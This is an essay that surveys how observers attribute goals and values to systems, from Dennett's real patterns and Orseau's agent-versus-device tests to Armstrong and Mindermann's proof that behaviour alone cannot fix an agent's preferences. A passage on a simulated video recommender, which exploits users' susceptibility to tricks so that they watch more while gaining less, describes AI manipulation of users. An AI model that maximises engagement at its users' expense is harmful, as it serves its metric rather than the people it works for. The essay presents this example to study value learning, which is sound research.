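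These experiments are good evidence that people use the optimality assumption and adjust it for obstacles, effort and ignorance, but not that the assumption is true. The researchers mostly measured how well a model matched people's judgements, and the characters were often shapes on a screen that didn't want anything. Infants who treat a circle as an efficient agent might be using a rule that predicts their parents' behaviour well, but the experiments would have come out the same way if it didn't.

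## Comparing a goal-based description with a mechanical one

People easily attribute goals, even to things that have none. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory floated tiny nickel spheres on water and applied an alternating magnetic field, which made the spheres assemble into "snakes". With a plastic bead for a head, a snake swam about erratically, picked up loose spheres and went faster as it grew. Magnetism and fluid mechanics fully explain this behaviour, but beim Graben (2018) notes in *Contextual emergence of intentionality* that it is tempting to call such a snake hungry. He thinks that being predictable from the intentional stance is necessary for really having beliefs and desires, but not sufficient.

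A stricter test is to add the length of a description to that of a list of its errors. A goal-based description is justified if this total is lower than the total for the best rival description of the same behaviour. The rival may be a mechanical rule, a plain list of what happened, or the claim that the system acts at random.

Suppose the café sells ten drinks, any of which may have run out, so the woman could face 1,023 different menus. Specifying what she orders from each menu in a table would take about 2,290 bits (one bit settles one yes-or-no question). If she always orders her favourite of the drinks available, a ranking of the ten produces the same table and takes about 22 bits. But if the café never ran out of anything, the table would have one entry and take only 3.3 bits, and most of the ranking would be unnecessary. A goal-based description therefore saves the most bits when the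 same goal leads to different actions in many situations.

A better mechanical description than the table is the rule "Go down this list and order the first drink available", which is no longer than the ranking. The two descriptions are then equally good, as they were for the thermostat. The ranking is better only if, combined with facts about the world, it also predicts behavior the rule doesn't cover, such as the woman walking to another café when this one has only water left.

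### Listing the exceptions to a bar code

The idea of testing a pattern by the length of its description comes from *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991). Dennett printed six "frames", each with ten rows of ninety dots. His program printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, to make five black bars, but it also added a different amount of random noise to most of the frames. The bars are almost perfect in one frame and invisible in another.

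Transmitting a frame by giving the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. The alternative is to state the pattern, which Dennett calls *bar code*, and list the dots that break it. He adopts the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition that a series is random if no description of it is shorter than the full list. For Dennett, data contain a real pattern if a shorter description exists, whether or not anyone can think of it.

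If a fraction *p* of the dots are exceptions, an efficient code needs about

900 × [−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)]

bits to record which ones they are.

| Noise | Exceptions | Bits to record them | Bits left for stating the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 73 | 827 |
| 25% | 225 | 730 | 170 |
| 50% | 450 | 900 | 0 |

If stating the pattern takes 50 bits, the total at 25% noise is 780 bits, still fewer than the full list takes. At 50% noise the total is 950 bits, so describing the dots as bar code takes more bits than listing them all. A description can therefore be useful even if it is wrong about a quarter of the data, which is encouraging for predicting people from their values. But the exceptions have to be encoded efficiently. Identifying each one by its number takes about 10 bits, so at 25% noise the exceptions alone would take about 2,200 bits.

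Dennett argues that any names for the frames must belong to a general naming scheme, and a scheme with a name for every possible frame needs names 900 bits long. Labeling the frames A to F and transmitting a single letter therefore doesn't count as a shorter description. The same requirement rules out goals that an observer makes up to fit whatever a system did.

His definition has the odd consequence that even the frame with no visible bars may contain a real pattern. The noise came from a computer's random number generator, which is itself a short program. Someone who knew the program and its starting number could reproduce every exception, but nobody looking at the frame could use that pattern to predict anything.

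### A chess player in the Game of Life

John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of square cells, each of which is on or off and has eight neighbours. If exactly two neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it will be on at the next step, and in every other case it will be off. This rule is the whole physics of the grid, and anyone who applies it to a known starting state can predict every cell without error.

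Some shapes persist, such as the *glider*, a group of five cells that reappears a little further along the diagonal every four steps, and the *eater*, which can destroy a glider and then repair itself. Predicting in terms of gliders and eaters saves a great deal of work, but the prediction can fail if stray debris breaks one of them. Mathematicians have proved that such parts could make up a general-purpose computer, which could run a chess program. William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about 10¹³ cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide.

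Predicting the machine's next move from the physics would require following a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps, or roughly a billion billion updates. Someone who knew it was playing chess could instead look for White's best move and predict which stream of gliders would come out. This prediction could fail if the program played badly or debris damaged the machine.

The physical description uses the rule for the cells, which takes only a few lines to state and is never wrong, but it also needs the starting state of the cells to predict anything. The chess description needs the position on the board, the rules, the aim of winning, and a key matching gliders to moves. The key counts towards the description's length. The added length is acceptable if the observer fixes the key once and uses it for every later move. If the key needs revising after each move, it amounts to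 a list of moves.

Description length also leaves out the time needed to calculate a prediction, which matters to Dennett. He imagines two people, Jones and Brown, betting on the next dot in a series. Jones relies on the bar code pattern and expects frequent errors, while Brown has found a regularity in what Jones treats as noise and expects an error rate of only 5%. If Jones's error rate is 25%, Brown saves about 470 bits on every 900 dots, so with enough data his total description is shorter, however complicated his pattern is. Jones may still make more money, because his simple rule lets him place more bets. Dennett thinks the better choice depends on how dangerous errors are and how much calculation one can do.

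### Two interpretations of the same person

Dennett then has Brown and Jones predict what a person, Ella, will do, using different accounts of her beliefs and desires. They usually agree. When they disagree, sometimes one is right and sometimes the other, and neither can find anything in his errors that would help him improve. They may even disagree about whether she will kill herself. If she does, and Brown predicted it but Jones did not, Jones can treat his error as the same kind of miss as Brown's when Brown predicted that she would order the steak and she had the lobster.

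In the moments before such an act, the evidence would start to favour Brown. But Dennett argues that the interpreters could notice this only by examining details they had both agreed to ignore. He concludes that two accounts of a person can be equally good over the long run yet conflict on crucial points, with no deeper fact that makes one of them correct.

The length test suggests that neither Brown nor Jones has the best description of Ella on the points they dispute. Suppose they disagree about 100 of her choices between two options, each gives his own prediction a probability of 90%, and each is right 50 times. Either of them would need about 174 bits to record what Ella did, while a third observer who gave even odds whenever they disagreed would need 100. The third observer would have to state both accounts, but over a long enough period the saving outweighs that extra length. The best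 available description therefore treats Ella as unsettled on the disputed points. This fits Dennett's view that there is no hidden fact, but not the idea that each interpreter has found a pattern that nobody could improve on.

### Agents and devices in a maze

Orseau and colleagues compare the two descriptions mathematically. In their example, a triangle moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An observer who sees only the triangle's moves calculates how probable they would be if it were a *device*, which reacts to its surroundings, and if it were an *agent*, which tries to reach a balloon.

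1. **The device mixture.** A device reacts to the kind of cell in front of it, of which there are six, and to its own last move, of which there are four, so it can be in 24 contexts. The observer doesn't know how it reacts in each, and therefore averages over every possible set of probabilities. This amounts to learning from experience. If the triangle has been in a context *N* times and has made a certain move *n* times, the probability of that move next time is (*n* + 1)/(*N* + 4). A triangle that always does the same thing in a context starts at 1/4, then goes to 2/5, 3/6 and 4/7.
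2. **The goal mixture.** For each balloon, the observer works out the best moves from every square. The agent chooses among moves by the epsilon-greedy rule, and the observer averages over ε and then over the four balloons with equal weight.
3. **Bayes' rule.** If both hypotheses start with a probability of one half, the probability that the triangle is an agent is

P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)].

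Orseau and colleagues report each probability as a *negative log likelihood*, −ln P(moves), for which lower is better. Dividing it by 0.69 gives the number of bits that an efficient code based on the hypothesis would need to record the moves. It therefore measures the same thing as the total for the bar code, which includes the bits needed to identify the device or goal and the extra bits due to errors. If the negative log likelihoods of the two hypotheses differ by *d*, the odds are *e*ᵈ to 1 in favor of the one with the lower value.

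| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for a device |
| Turning at each wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for a device |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Taking 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for a device |

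(For circling and for turning at walls, the final probabilities that Orseau and colleagues print imply lower odds than their likelihoods do, though still at least 30 million to 1.)

The 66-step detour is stronger evidence of an agent than the direct route, even though the triangle wasted many steps. Orseau and colleagues explain that the balloon was hard to reach, and that this outweighed the inefficiency of the route. An observer who accepted only perfect agents would not have recognized the triangle as an agent.

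The wall-following result is less conclusive than it seems from the odds. The rule is far better than the four goals in the mixture, but those goals all concerned balloons. Nobody compared the rule with a goal about walls, such as the triangle wanting to avoid them.

When the triangle moves at random, Orseau and colleagues' method gives a 92% probability that it is a device. But assigning each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 gives a log loss of 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which is lower than that of either hypothesis. If chance had been a third hypothesis with the same starting probability, it would have ended up at about 95%. The choice of rival hypotheses therefore matters, because when a test allows only two descriptions, one of them will usually end up more probable even if both are useless.

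### How the verdict depends on the models allowed

In another trial the triangle headed for one balloon, turned back before reaching it, and went to the green one. An agent with a single goal would have had to make many mistakes to move like this. The figure was 92.14 for the agent and 64.49 for the device, which makes the odds about a trillion to 1 in favour of a device.

Orseau and colleagues then allowed the agent to change its goal. It does so at step *t* with probability 1/(*t* + 1), so switching is likely at first and rarer later. For the same moves by the triangle, the agent's figure fell to 30.30, and the odds became about 700 trillion to 1 in favour of an agent.

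The new model's figure includes a penalty for allowing goals to change, so the model was not merely an excuse for the agent's failure. It was also reasonable in advance, because people do change their minds. But Orseau and colleagues did not extend the device models in a comparable way. Enormous odds of this kind measure confidence that one set of models is better than another, but they don't account for models that nobody included.

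The two hypotheses also start with different information. The agent hypothesis is given a map of the whole maze and a method for finding the best route, neither of which counts towards its length. The device hypothesis can use only the cell in front and the last move. A device that could sense its own position might learn a route by repeating it, but it would fail if someone moved the balloon.

Orseau and colleagues discuss this problem for a more general version of their method, in which devices can be any computer program and shorter programs have higher starting probabilities. A device program could then contain a general planner and a statement of the goal. The shortest device description would exceed the agent description by at most the length of that planner, so there would be a fixed limit on the evidence for an agent. If the observer also penalises programs for their running time,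 the limit becomes much weaker, but then nearly everything may look like an agent, because the time agents spend planning is not counted. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the length penalty on goals. This is reasonable, but it makes the border between agents and devices depend partly on how the observer chooses to penalise planning.

### Consistency instead of better prediction

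An alternative is to stop asking which description predicts better. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume that the observer already knows how the system's internal states change, and ask whether its states can consistently stand for beliefs. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent seeks reward but can't directly see the state of the world.) The observer assigns each internal state a belief about some hidden condition, and also proposes a reward function. The interpretation is consistent if two things hold:

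- whenever an input changes the internal state, the new state stands for the belief that Bayes' rule would produce from the old one;
- the system's output is always the best action, given that belief and the rewards.

One example is a machine based on a problem by Edward Sondik. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability it assigns to a hidden condition having the value 1. From 0.5, the state moves to 0.648 if the machine receives signal 1 and to 0.12 if it receives signal 2. Bayes' rule gives exactly the same probabilities in Sondik's problem. The machine takes one action when its state is below 0.1188 and the other when it is above, which is also the best policy for the problem. The machine never receives rewards, because these exist only in the interpretation. Its beliefs could also be false, since an agent can reason consistently from a wrong model.

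Biehl and Virgo's two conditions prevent an observer from inventing a new belief for every action. But they are both too strict and too lenient as a test of whether a description is worth having. They are too strict because they exclude people, since nobody updates their beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule. They are too lenient because even a lectern trivially satisfies both conditions if an observer gives it a single unchanging belief and a reward for staying put. Biehl and Virgo offer the conditions only as an example of what a precise answer could look like, and don't claim that they are realistic for living things.

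### A goal for every system

The definition in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) is also lenient. The paper considers an observer who knows how a system would respond to any series of inputs, but knows nothing about its internal workings. The observer attributes to the system a picture of its environment and a goal, which is some event that the system tries to bring about at least once. The paper proves that every system has such an interpretation under which it acts perfectly. It also proves that a system is the *only* perfect one for some goal and environment if and only if it is deterministic.

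The proof relies on a trivial interpretation, in which the system believes that it must do exactly what it does or lose all hope of success. McGregor and colleagues call the result, in a sense, a "no-go theorem" for attempts such as Orseau's to recognise agents from their behaviour. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they question whether behaviour can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle.

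Requiring the attributed beliefs to make sense over time doesn't help much either. McGregor and colleagues prove that if an interpretation fits now, an updated version of it will fit after the next input, at least for agents with unlimited memory. But the updated version can attribute a belief that the agent thinks is unlikely. Suppose a woman needs to get one letter to a friend who lives at one of two addresses, and has posted a copy to the one she gives a probability of 0.9. She should send a second copy to the other address, because if he lives at the first he already has the letter. Her behaviour then fits a belief that he lives at the second address, though she thinks he probably doesn't. Someone who infers beliefs from actions therefore has to allow for what the agent may already have achieved.

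The theorem refutes the idea that a system is an agent if some goal makes its behaviour optimal, but not a comparison of description lengths, because trivial goals need long descriptions. An observer who says that the circling triangle wanted to make exactly those 25 moves has to list them, which takes 50 bits, while the device description takes about 26. Saying instead that the triangle believes it must follow a certain rule takes slightly more bits than stating the rule, so the mechanical description is still shorter. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't determine which attributions are better, and they doubt that the trivial ones would often be fruitful. Their doubt about an absolute border still stands, since description lengths depend on the language and models that the observer starts with.

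### Measuring goal-directedness by degrees

A yes-or-no verdict also discards information about how well a goal fits. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define a score for this fit, called maximum entropy goal-directedness. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves left or right. For each level of success the mouse could have at reaching the cheese, they take the most random policy that achieves it, which is a Boltzmann policy. They then pick the policy that best predicts the mouse's moves and measure how much better it predicts them than a coin toss does.

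A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats (0.28 bits) per choice, and one that always does scores 0.69 nats (1 bit). The calculation is the same as for the bar code. With 20% noise, each choice takes 0.72 bits to record instead of 1, which is 0.28 bits fewer.

Multiplying all the utilities by ten doesn't change the score, and a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its choices are just as unlikely to be accidental. MacDermott and colleagues also tried the measure in a small grid with a cliff. When they enlarged the target area, policies that were optimal for reaching it scored lower, because more policies would have done well by chance. But the score stayed high when they searched for the best-fitting goal, because the policies headed for the nearest squares and so fitted a narrower goal.

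The score depends heavily on which outcomes the observer considers. If a goal can be about the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, which is the trivial interpretation again. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining goals over outcomes such as getting the cheese. However, their baseline is chance rather than the best mechanical description. A mouse that follows the rule "move towards the smell" gets the maximum score, even though the rule predicts its behaviour as well as the goal does. The score therefore measures how well a goal fits the behaviour, but can't show that a goal-based description is better than a mechanical one.

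Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that goal-directedness scores measure only the fit between a formal model and a system, and are therefore not objective. One of their arguments is that behavior may not show how specific a goal is. A mouse in a maze might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its trips through the maze may not show which. They also point out that calculating the score can become intractable when two mice react to each other.

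The problem of detail is real but often manageable. If two goals predict the same moves, the observer can use the shorter one until a test separates them, such as offering the mouse a different food. The general objection proves less than the title suggests, because once the model is fixed, how well a goal fits is a matter of fact, as is the success of the intentional stance. But a score means little unless the observer states the model. Systems with very different internal workings can also behave alike, so *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that behaviour alone is a poor guide to agency.

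### Whether beliefs and desires are real

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent's wants are real when a description based on them is shorter than a mechanical one and predicts well. Dennett compares five answers and points out that even the philosophers who disagree most agree that everyday talk of beliefs and desires predicts people's behavior well.

Jerry Fodor, as Dennett presents him, holds that beliefs are structures in the brain, something like sentences in an inner language. On this view, the pattern in behaviour is the blurred result of a clean process inside, just as the earlier frames came from a program that printed perfect bars and added noise. Dennett made a second set of frames to show that such a pattern need not come from a clean process. He scattered black dots most thickly around five evenly spaced columns, with no sharp edges. Then he repeatedly picked a strip three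 dots high at random and gave the strip its majority colour. Fairly crisp bars appeared, although no part of the process had contained any.

He and Paul Churchland suspect that language does something similar to minds. A person who has to answer "tea" or "coffee" will seem to have a definite preference, even if whatever produced the answer is much less definite. The frames show only that this is possible. Whether people's wants correspond to separate structures in their brains is a question for neuroscience, and predicting the woman's order correctly doesn't settle it.

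Churchland goes further and expects neuroscience to find a pattern so much better that scientists will stop believing that beliefs exist. Dennett agrees that a description of every neuron would predict more, but, like the list of 900 dots, it may be too cumbersome for anyone to prefer. Churchland could still be right if the new description were compact as well as accurate, but no model of a nervous system yet provides such a description for predicting what people choose.

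Donald Davidson thinks that beliefs are real and that different accounts of them are like Fahrenheit and Celsius, two scales for the same facts. Dennett thinks this analogy makes the differences between accounts seem too harmless. Both temperature scales lead to the same prediction about whether water will freeze, but in his example Brown and Jones make different predictions about what Ella will do.

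Dennett reads Richard Rorty as saying that the pattern a goal-based description picks out exists only in the eyes of the beholders. Dennett answers that followers of astrology also see patterns everywhere, but nobody has got rich by betting on those patterns, only by selling them to other people. This difference seems decisive to me, because predictions based on what people want succeed even when the person predicting has no influence on the outcome.

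Dennett calls his position "mild realism". He holds that beliefs and desires are as real as centres of gravity, which summarise real forces even though nobody could find one as an object inside a body. He also thinks that such predictive patterns have causal power. For example, a sign saying "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and the size of the crowd depends more on what people take the sign to mean than on its colour or typeface.

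In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), James Ladyman and Don Ross developed this into a general theory of what exists, with two changes. First, a real pattern must be *projectible*, which means roughly that it supports predictions about cases beyond the data that revealed it. A description that compresses one frame but fails on the next doesn't qualify. Second, the pattern must not be redundant, meaning that no other real pattern yields the same information with less computation. They measure computation by *logical depth*, which is roughly the time needed to work out the data from their shortest description, so their test takes account of computing time as well as description length.

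The ban on redundancy rules out the lectern's desire to stay where it is without appealing to what any particular observer needs, which Dennett's early account could not do. The limit is set by what a physically possible computer could do, not by what humans find convenient. The woman's taste for tea would be a real pattern if it predicts what she will do in new situations and no physically possible computer could get those predictions from something else with less computation. Nobody can prove the second condition, but it becomes more credible each time a proposed mechanical alternative turns out to be longer, slower or less accurate.

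## Separating what an agent wants from how well it pursues it

Even if the best available description of the woman is in terms of her values, the friend still has to work out what they are. He can observe only her policy, which her planner produces from her reward function (π = *p*(*R*)). If she does something odd, she may want something unusual, or she may be bad at getting what she wants.

Suppose a woman eats cake whenever someone offers it at a party but refuses it at home. She may want to eat healthily but give in when everyone around her is eating. Or she may enjoy cake more in company. Offering her more cake in the same two settings won't show which is true, because she would behave the same way in either case.

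### Why every reward function fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. Even an observer who knows what the agent would do in every possible situation cannot rule out any reward function from that knowledge alone, because for any policy π and any reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π.

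To prove this, let *p* be the planner for which *p*(*R*) = π for every reward function *R*. An observer could therefore claim that the woman wants only to collect stamps, but is so bad at pursuing this that the desire has no effect on what she does.

Several reward functions can make the same policy optimal, but researchers can often reduce that ambiguity by watching the agent in many environments. This doesn't work when the planner is also unknown, because a planner that ignores the reward function can reproduce the agent's behaviour in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann see their result as an instance of Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

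The ambiguity is harmful because the candidate reward functions don't all recommend similar actions. Suppose a well-meaning host decides for the woman whether she eats cake, once at a party and once at home. On each occasion the right choice is worth 1 to her and the wrong one −1, so the host's plan scores between −2 and 2. A plan's *regret* is the best possible score minus the plan's score, so the largest possible regret is 4.

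If the plan scores *x* under one reward function, it scores −*x* under the same function with its signs reversed. The two regrets are 2 − *x* and 2 + *x*, which add up to 4, so at least one of them is 2 or more. Both reward functions fit everything the woman does, so the host can't rule out a regret of at least half the worst possible.

Tom Everitt and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in 2017 for agents whose reward signal may be corrupt, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to unknown planners. In the cake example, a host who tossed a coin on each occasion would have an expected regret of at most 2. Without an assumption about the woman's rationality, even complete knowledge of her behaviour gives the host no better guarantee.

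### Three degenerate decompositions

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three pairs of planner and reward function that anyone can construct from a policy without understanding the agent. The first combines an indifferent planner, which produces the policy regardless of the rewards, with a reward function that is zero everywhere. The second combines a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else. The third reverses the signs of both the greedy planner and its reward function, so the agent dislikes everything it does and always picks what it likes least.

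Suppose people offer the woman cake 30 times over a few months, 4 times at parties and 26 times at home. The table compares the three degenerate pairs with the friend's account.

| Description | Party: eat / refuse | Home: eat / refuse | Planner | Times her action beat the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Eats at parties and refuses at home, whatever the rewards | 0 of 30 |
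| Greedy planner, reward for whatever she does | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Takes the action with the higher reward | 30 of 30 |
| Greedy pair with both signs reversed | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Takes the action with the lower reward | 0 of 30 |
| Wants health, sometimes weak | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | Takes the action with the higher reward, except at parties | 26 of 30 |

All four descriptions reproduce her behaviour perfectly, but they have very different implications for someone who wants to help her, such as a host wondering whether to put the cake out of sight.

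### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. They argue as follows:

1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can get the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. This takes one short instruction, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy.
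2. Anyone who has the policy can build each degenerate pair with a few more instructions, such as "return 1 if the policy would take this action, and 0 otherwise".
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most a few instructions longer than the simplest pair that fits.

Reversing both signs in a sensible pair also gives a description that fits the same behavior. Suppose the woman wants health and mostly pursues it. In another description, only a few symbols longer, she wants to be ill and mostly does the opposite of what she wants. A host who believed the second description and tried to give her what she wants would keep serving her cake.

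These results depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to languages in which the basic operations are short. They also consider including running time in the measure of simplicity, but this doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs. But an observer could then divide the complexity between them at will by using the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in others.

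Description length worked better for distinguishing agents from devices because Orseau and colleagues fixed a short list of goals in advance, along with everything about the planner except its error rate. When the planner can be anything, attaching a zero reward function turns a mechanical description into a "goal-based" one.

### What the optimality assumption excludes

In the cake example the woman has only two actions, so the naive optimality assumption requires the one she takes to be better than the other. This excludes the zero reward function, under which the two are always equally good, and the reversed pair, under which she always takes the worse one. It also excludes the description in which she wants to be ill, under which her action is better on only 4 of the 30 occasions.

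However, this test accepts the greedy planner paired with a reward for whatever she does. That pair passes on all 30 occasions and would have passed whatever she did. It even does better than "wants health, sometimes weak", which fails at the four parties. If the friend requires every action to be optimising, he has to give up his own account, so he must require only that most of them are.

To exclude the reward for whatever she does, he must also require her values to be simpler than the behaviour they explain. This rules out a reward function that contains a copy of her whole policy but allows "she wants to be healthy", which is much shorter than a list of everything she eats and refuses, provided that the friend can look up which foods are healthy. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that limiting the complexity of the reward function doesn't help on its own, since the zero function is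 the simplest of all. It helps here because the optimality assumption has already excluded the zero function.

The demand for simplicity has little effect in an example this small. "Cake in company, none at home" is hardly longer than "health", and it is an ordinary taste. The greedy pair is degenerate because the observer built it by turning whatever she did into something she wanted, but this becomes obvious only over a long and varied record. A third candidate is that she wants to refuse cake at home and doesn't care either way at parties. This passes on the same 26 occasions as the friend's account and is about as short. Together, the two demands rule out some candidates, but they don't determine whether she regrets the cake she ate.

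### The price of assuming that people act well

Someone who relies on the optimality assumption will mistake systematic errors for desires. If the woman had eaten cake on four evenings with no pattern, the friend could treat these as random slips, because a reward function that explained them would have to list each evening and so would be long. But she eats cake at every party and never at home. A desire for cake at parties is short to state and explains all four evenings without any errors, so the friend has good reason to attribute it to her, even if she is annoyed with herself each time.

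Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. An observer who inferred the student's wants directly from this behaviour might conclude that the student likes losing sleep over deadlines and then missing them. The better explanation is the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. An observer who assumed the wrong bias, such as overvaluing short-term rewards, might wrongly infer that the student enjoyed writing late at night. Shah and colleagues add that we wouldn't want an AI system to delete the paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

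The same confusion can make a service look successful when it is harming its users. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a system that recommends one video a day out of 1,000. Each of the 150 simulated users had five numbers for what they enjoyed and five for how susceptible they were to tricks such as cliffhangers. The probability that a user would watch a video to the end was

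exp(−*d*₁² − *d*₂²),

where *d*₁ is the distance between the video and the user's tastes, and *d*₂ the distance between its tricks and the user's susceptibilities. Only *d*₁ affected how much the user benefited.

A system that knew all ten numbers and chose the video most likely to hold the user got people to watch to the end about 77% of the time, but they lost about 2.4 points per video compared with doing something else. A system that chose the video they would most enjoy got them to watch to the end only 46% of the time, but they gained about 3 points. Anyone who inferred the users' values from what they watched would have preferred the first system. Gorman and Armstrong chose the point scale and made tricks as powerful as tastes, so the simulation illustrates how much people's viewing can differ from what they want, but doesn't measure the actual difference.

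Manipulation makes the same difficulty more acute. A person's policy covers every situation, including those in which somebody has drugged her or shown her a manipulative advertisement. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that we can describe her either as always rational, with new wants whenever someone manipulates her, or as having fixed wants and being irrational when manipulated. Both descriptions fit her policy, but the optimality assumption favours the first.

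### Whether simplicity could suffice after all

The weakest part of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is the claim that a sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. They present it as a conjecture and give three arguments for it. The first is that a sensible pair has to specify the size of every bias. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full description of a person's planner would have to include this effect and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

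The second is that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures and individuals, and even within one person. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky argued with participants about a puzzle of choice under risk, some of them changed their minds about which answer was rational. The third is that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer someone's preferences from their behaviour.

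A critic replied that a pair can be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate the policy. A person's behaviour comes from a complicated brain, so any accurate description of it will be long. Suppose the shortest program for the woman's behaviour applies the sensible planner to the sensible reward function. Each degenerate pair contains her policy, so its shortest description would contain the sensible pair plus a few extra instructions. A search through all the pairs in order of length would therefore reach the sensible pair first.

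The critic also thought the argument proved too much. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions. These also have degenerate versions, such as a "law" that lists the whole history of the universe and ignores the initial conditions, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

Armstrong answered that a sensible pair determines how far the woman falls short of her own values in each situation, and the policy doesn't. He compared the pairs to two compressed files that unpack to the same picture. If one file also unpacks to a second, intricate picture that is at least partly independent of the first, it has to be larger. If there were a short method for getting the biases out of the policy, he would expect somebody to have found it by now. He thought physicists with unlimited data and computing power could finish their work, because they only have to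 predict what happens or would happen. Someone who could predict everything the woman would ever do would still have to decide which of her actions were mistakes.

The critic was not persuaded, because their disagreement was about whether the second picture is independent of the first. That objection is fair, and the conjecture remains unproved. But the possibility this leaves open is not very useful, because the degenerate pairs would lose by only a few instructions, and a change of programming language could reverse that. The shortest program for her behaviour might also have many parts, none clearly a reward function. The critic expected this too, and thought people would then have to argue about which parts to respect and which to correct.

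### Assumptions that people share about one another

People do infer one another's wants from behaviour, and they often agree with each other and with the person concerned. Armstrong's explanation is that evolution gave nearly everyone a similar *empathy module*, which turns observed behaviour into an estimate of someone's preferences, and a *prediction module*, which turns the estimate into a forecast. If *h* is the woman's observed behaviour and *h*⁺ is what she knows of it from the inside, including her own deliberations, then

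*E*_friend(*h*) ≈ *E*_barista(*h*) ≈ *E*_woman(*h*⁺),

where *E* is each person's empathy module. The friend and the barista agree because they process her behaviour in roughly the same way, and she agrees with them because she interprets herself in that way too. The forecasts tend to be good because the two modules evolved together.

On this account, the friend infers her wants from her behaviour together with what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which are premises about what counts as a want or a mistake, and which observed behaviour can't supply. Many are so familiar that nobody states them. One of Gorman and Armstrong's examples is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Another is that a person's moral values should take priority over her tastes when they conflict.

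If Armstrong is right, agreement between observers is weaker evidence than it seems, because the friend and the barista would agree even where their shared module was wrong. Successful forecasts are better evidence, although they test the planner and the reward function together. The modules also differ somewhat between cultures. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans tended to explain behaviour by a person's character, while Indians gave more weight to the circumstances. So one observer might think the woman ate the cake because she is weak-willed, and another might think she ate it because refusing would have been rude.

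Armstrong warns that programmers can rely on these modules without noticing. Someone building a clickbait detector has to collect articles that people will click on but wouldn't really want to read. Choosing them requires a judgement about what readers want, even though it feels like ordinary technical work. That judgement may be reliable only for familiar articles and readers.

Some people respond that these shared assumptions are obviously true, so we can infer wants from behaviour after all. Armstrong also accepts the assumptions and the conclusion, but he regards accepting the assumptions as a choice. He sees this as a slight difference of emphasis, related to whether one believes in moral facts.

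That seems right for a woman eating cake, where nobody seriously proposes the alternative assumptions. The difference in emphasis may matter more when the agent is unlike us, because people are more likely to check a premise if they remember choosing it. The optimality assumption is also normative. The friend's description of the woman is therefore compatible with the theorem, but he has to state the premises behind it.

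### What a wrong planner costs

Researchers who infer rewards assume a particular planner, usually exact maximisation or Boltzmann choice. Neither correctly describes how people choose. Whether this matters depends on how quickly the inferred reward becomes less accurate as the assumed planner departs from the real one.

Shah and colleagues tested this with 12 simulated agents in small mazes where seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. One agent was optimal, and five had a bias, such as planning only a few steps ahead or underestimating the risk of slipping. The other six were noisy versions of these. The researchers used several methods to infer the rewards from each agent's behaviour, then calculated how much real reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred rewards. They also moved the walls and tested how well each method predicted the agent's actions in the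 new layout.

| Method | Reward collected, average over 12 agents | Actions predicted, optimal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal agent | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assume Boltzmann choice | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 63.6% |
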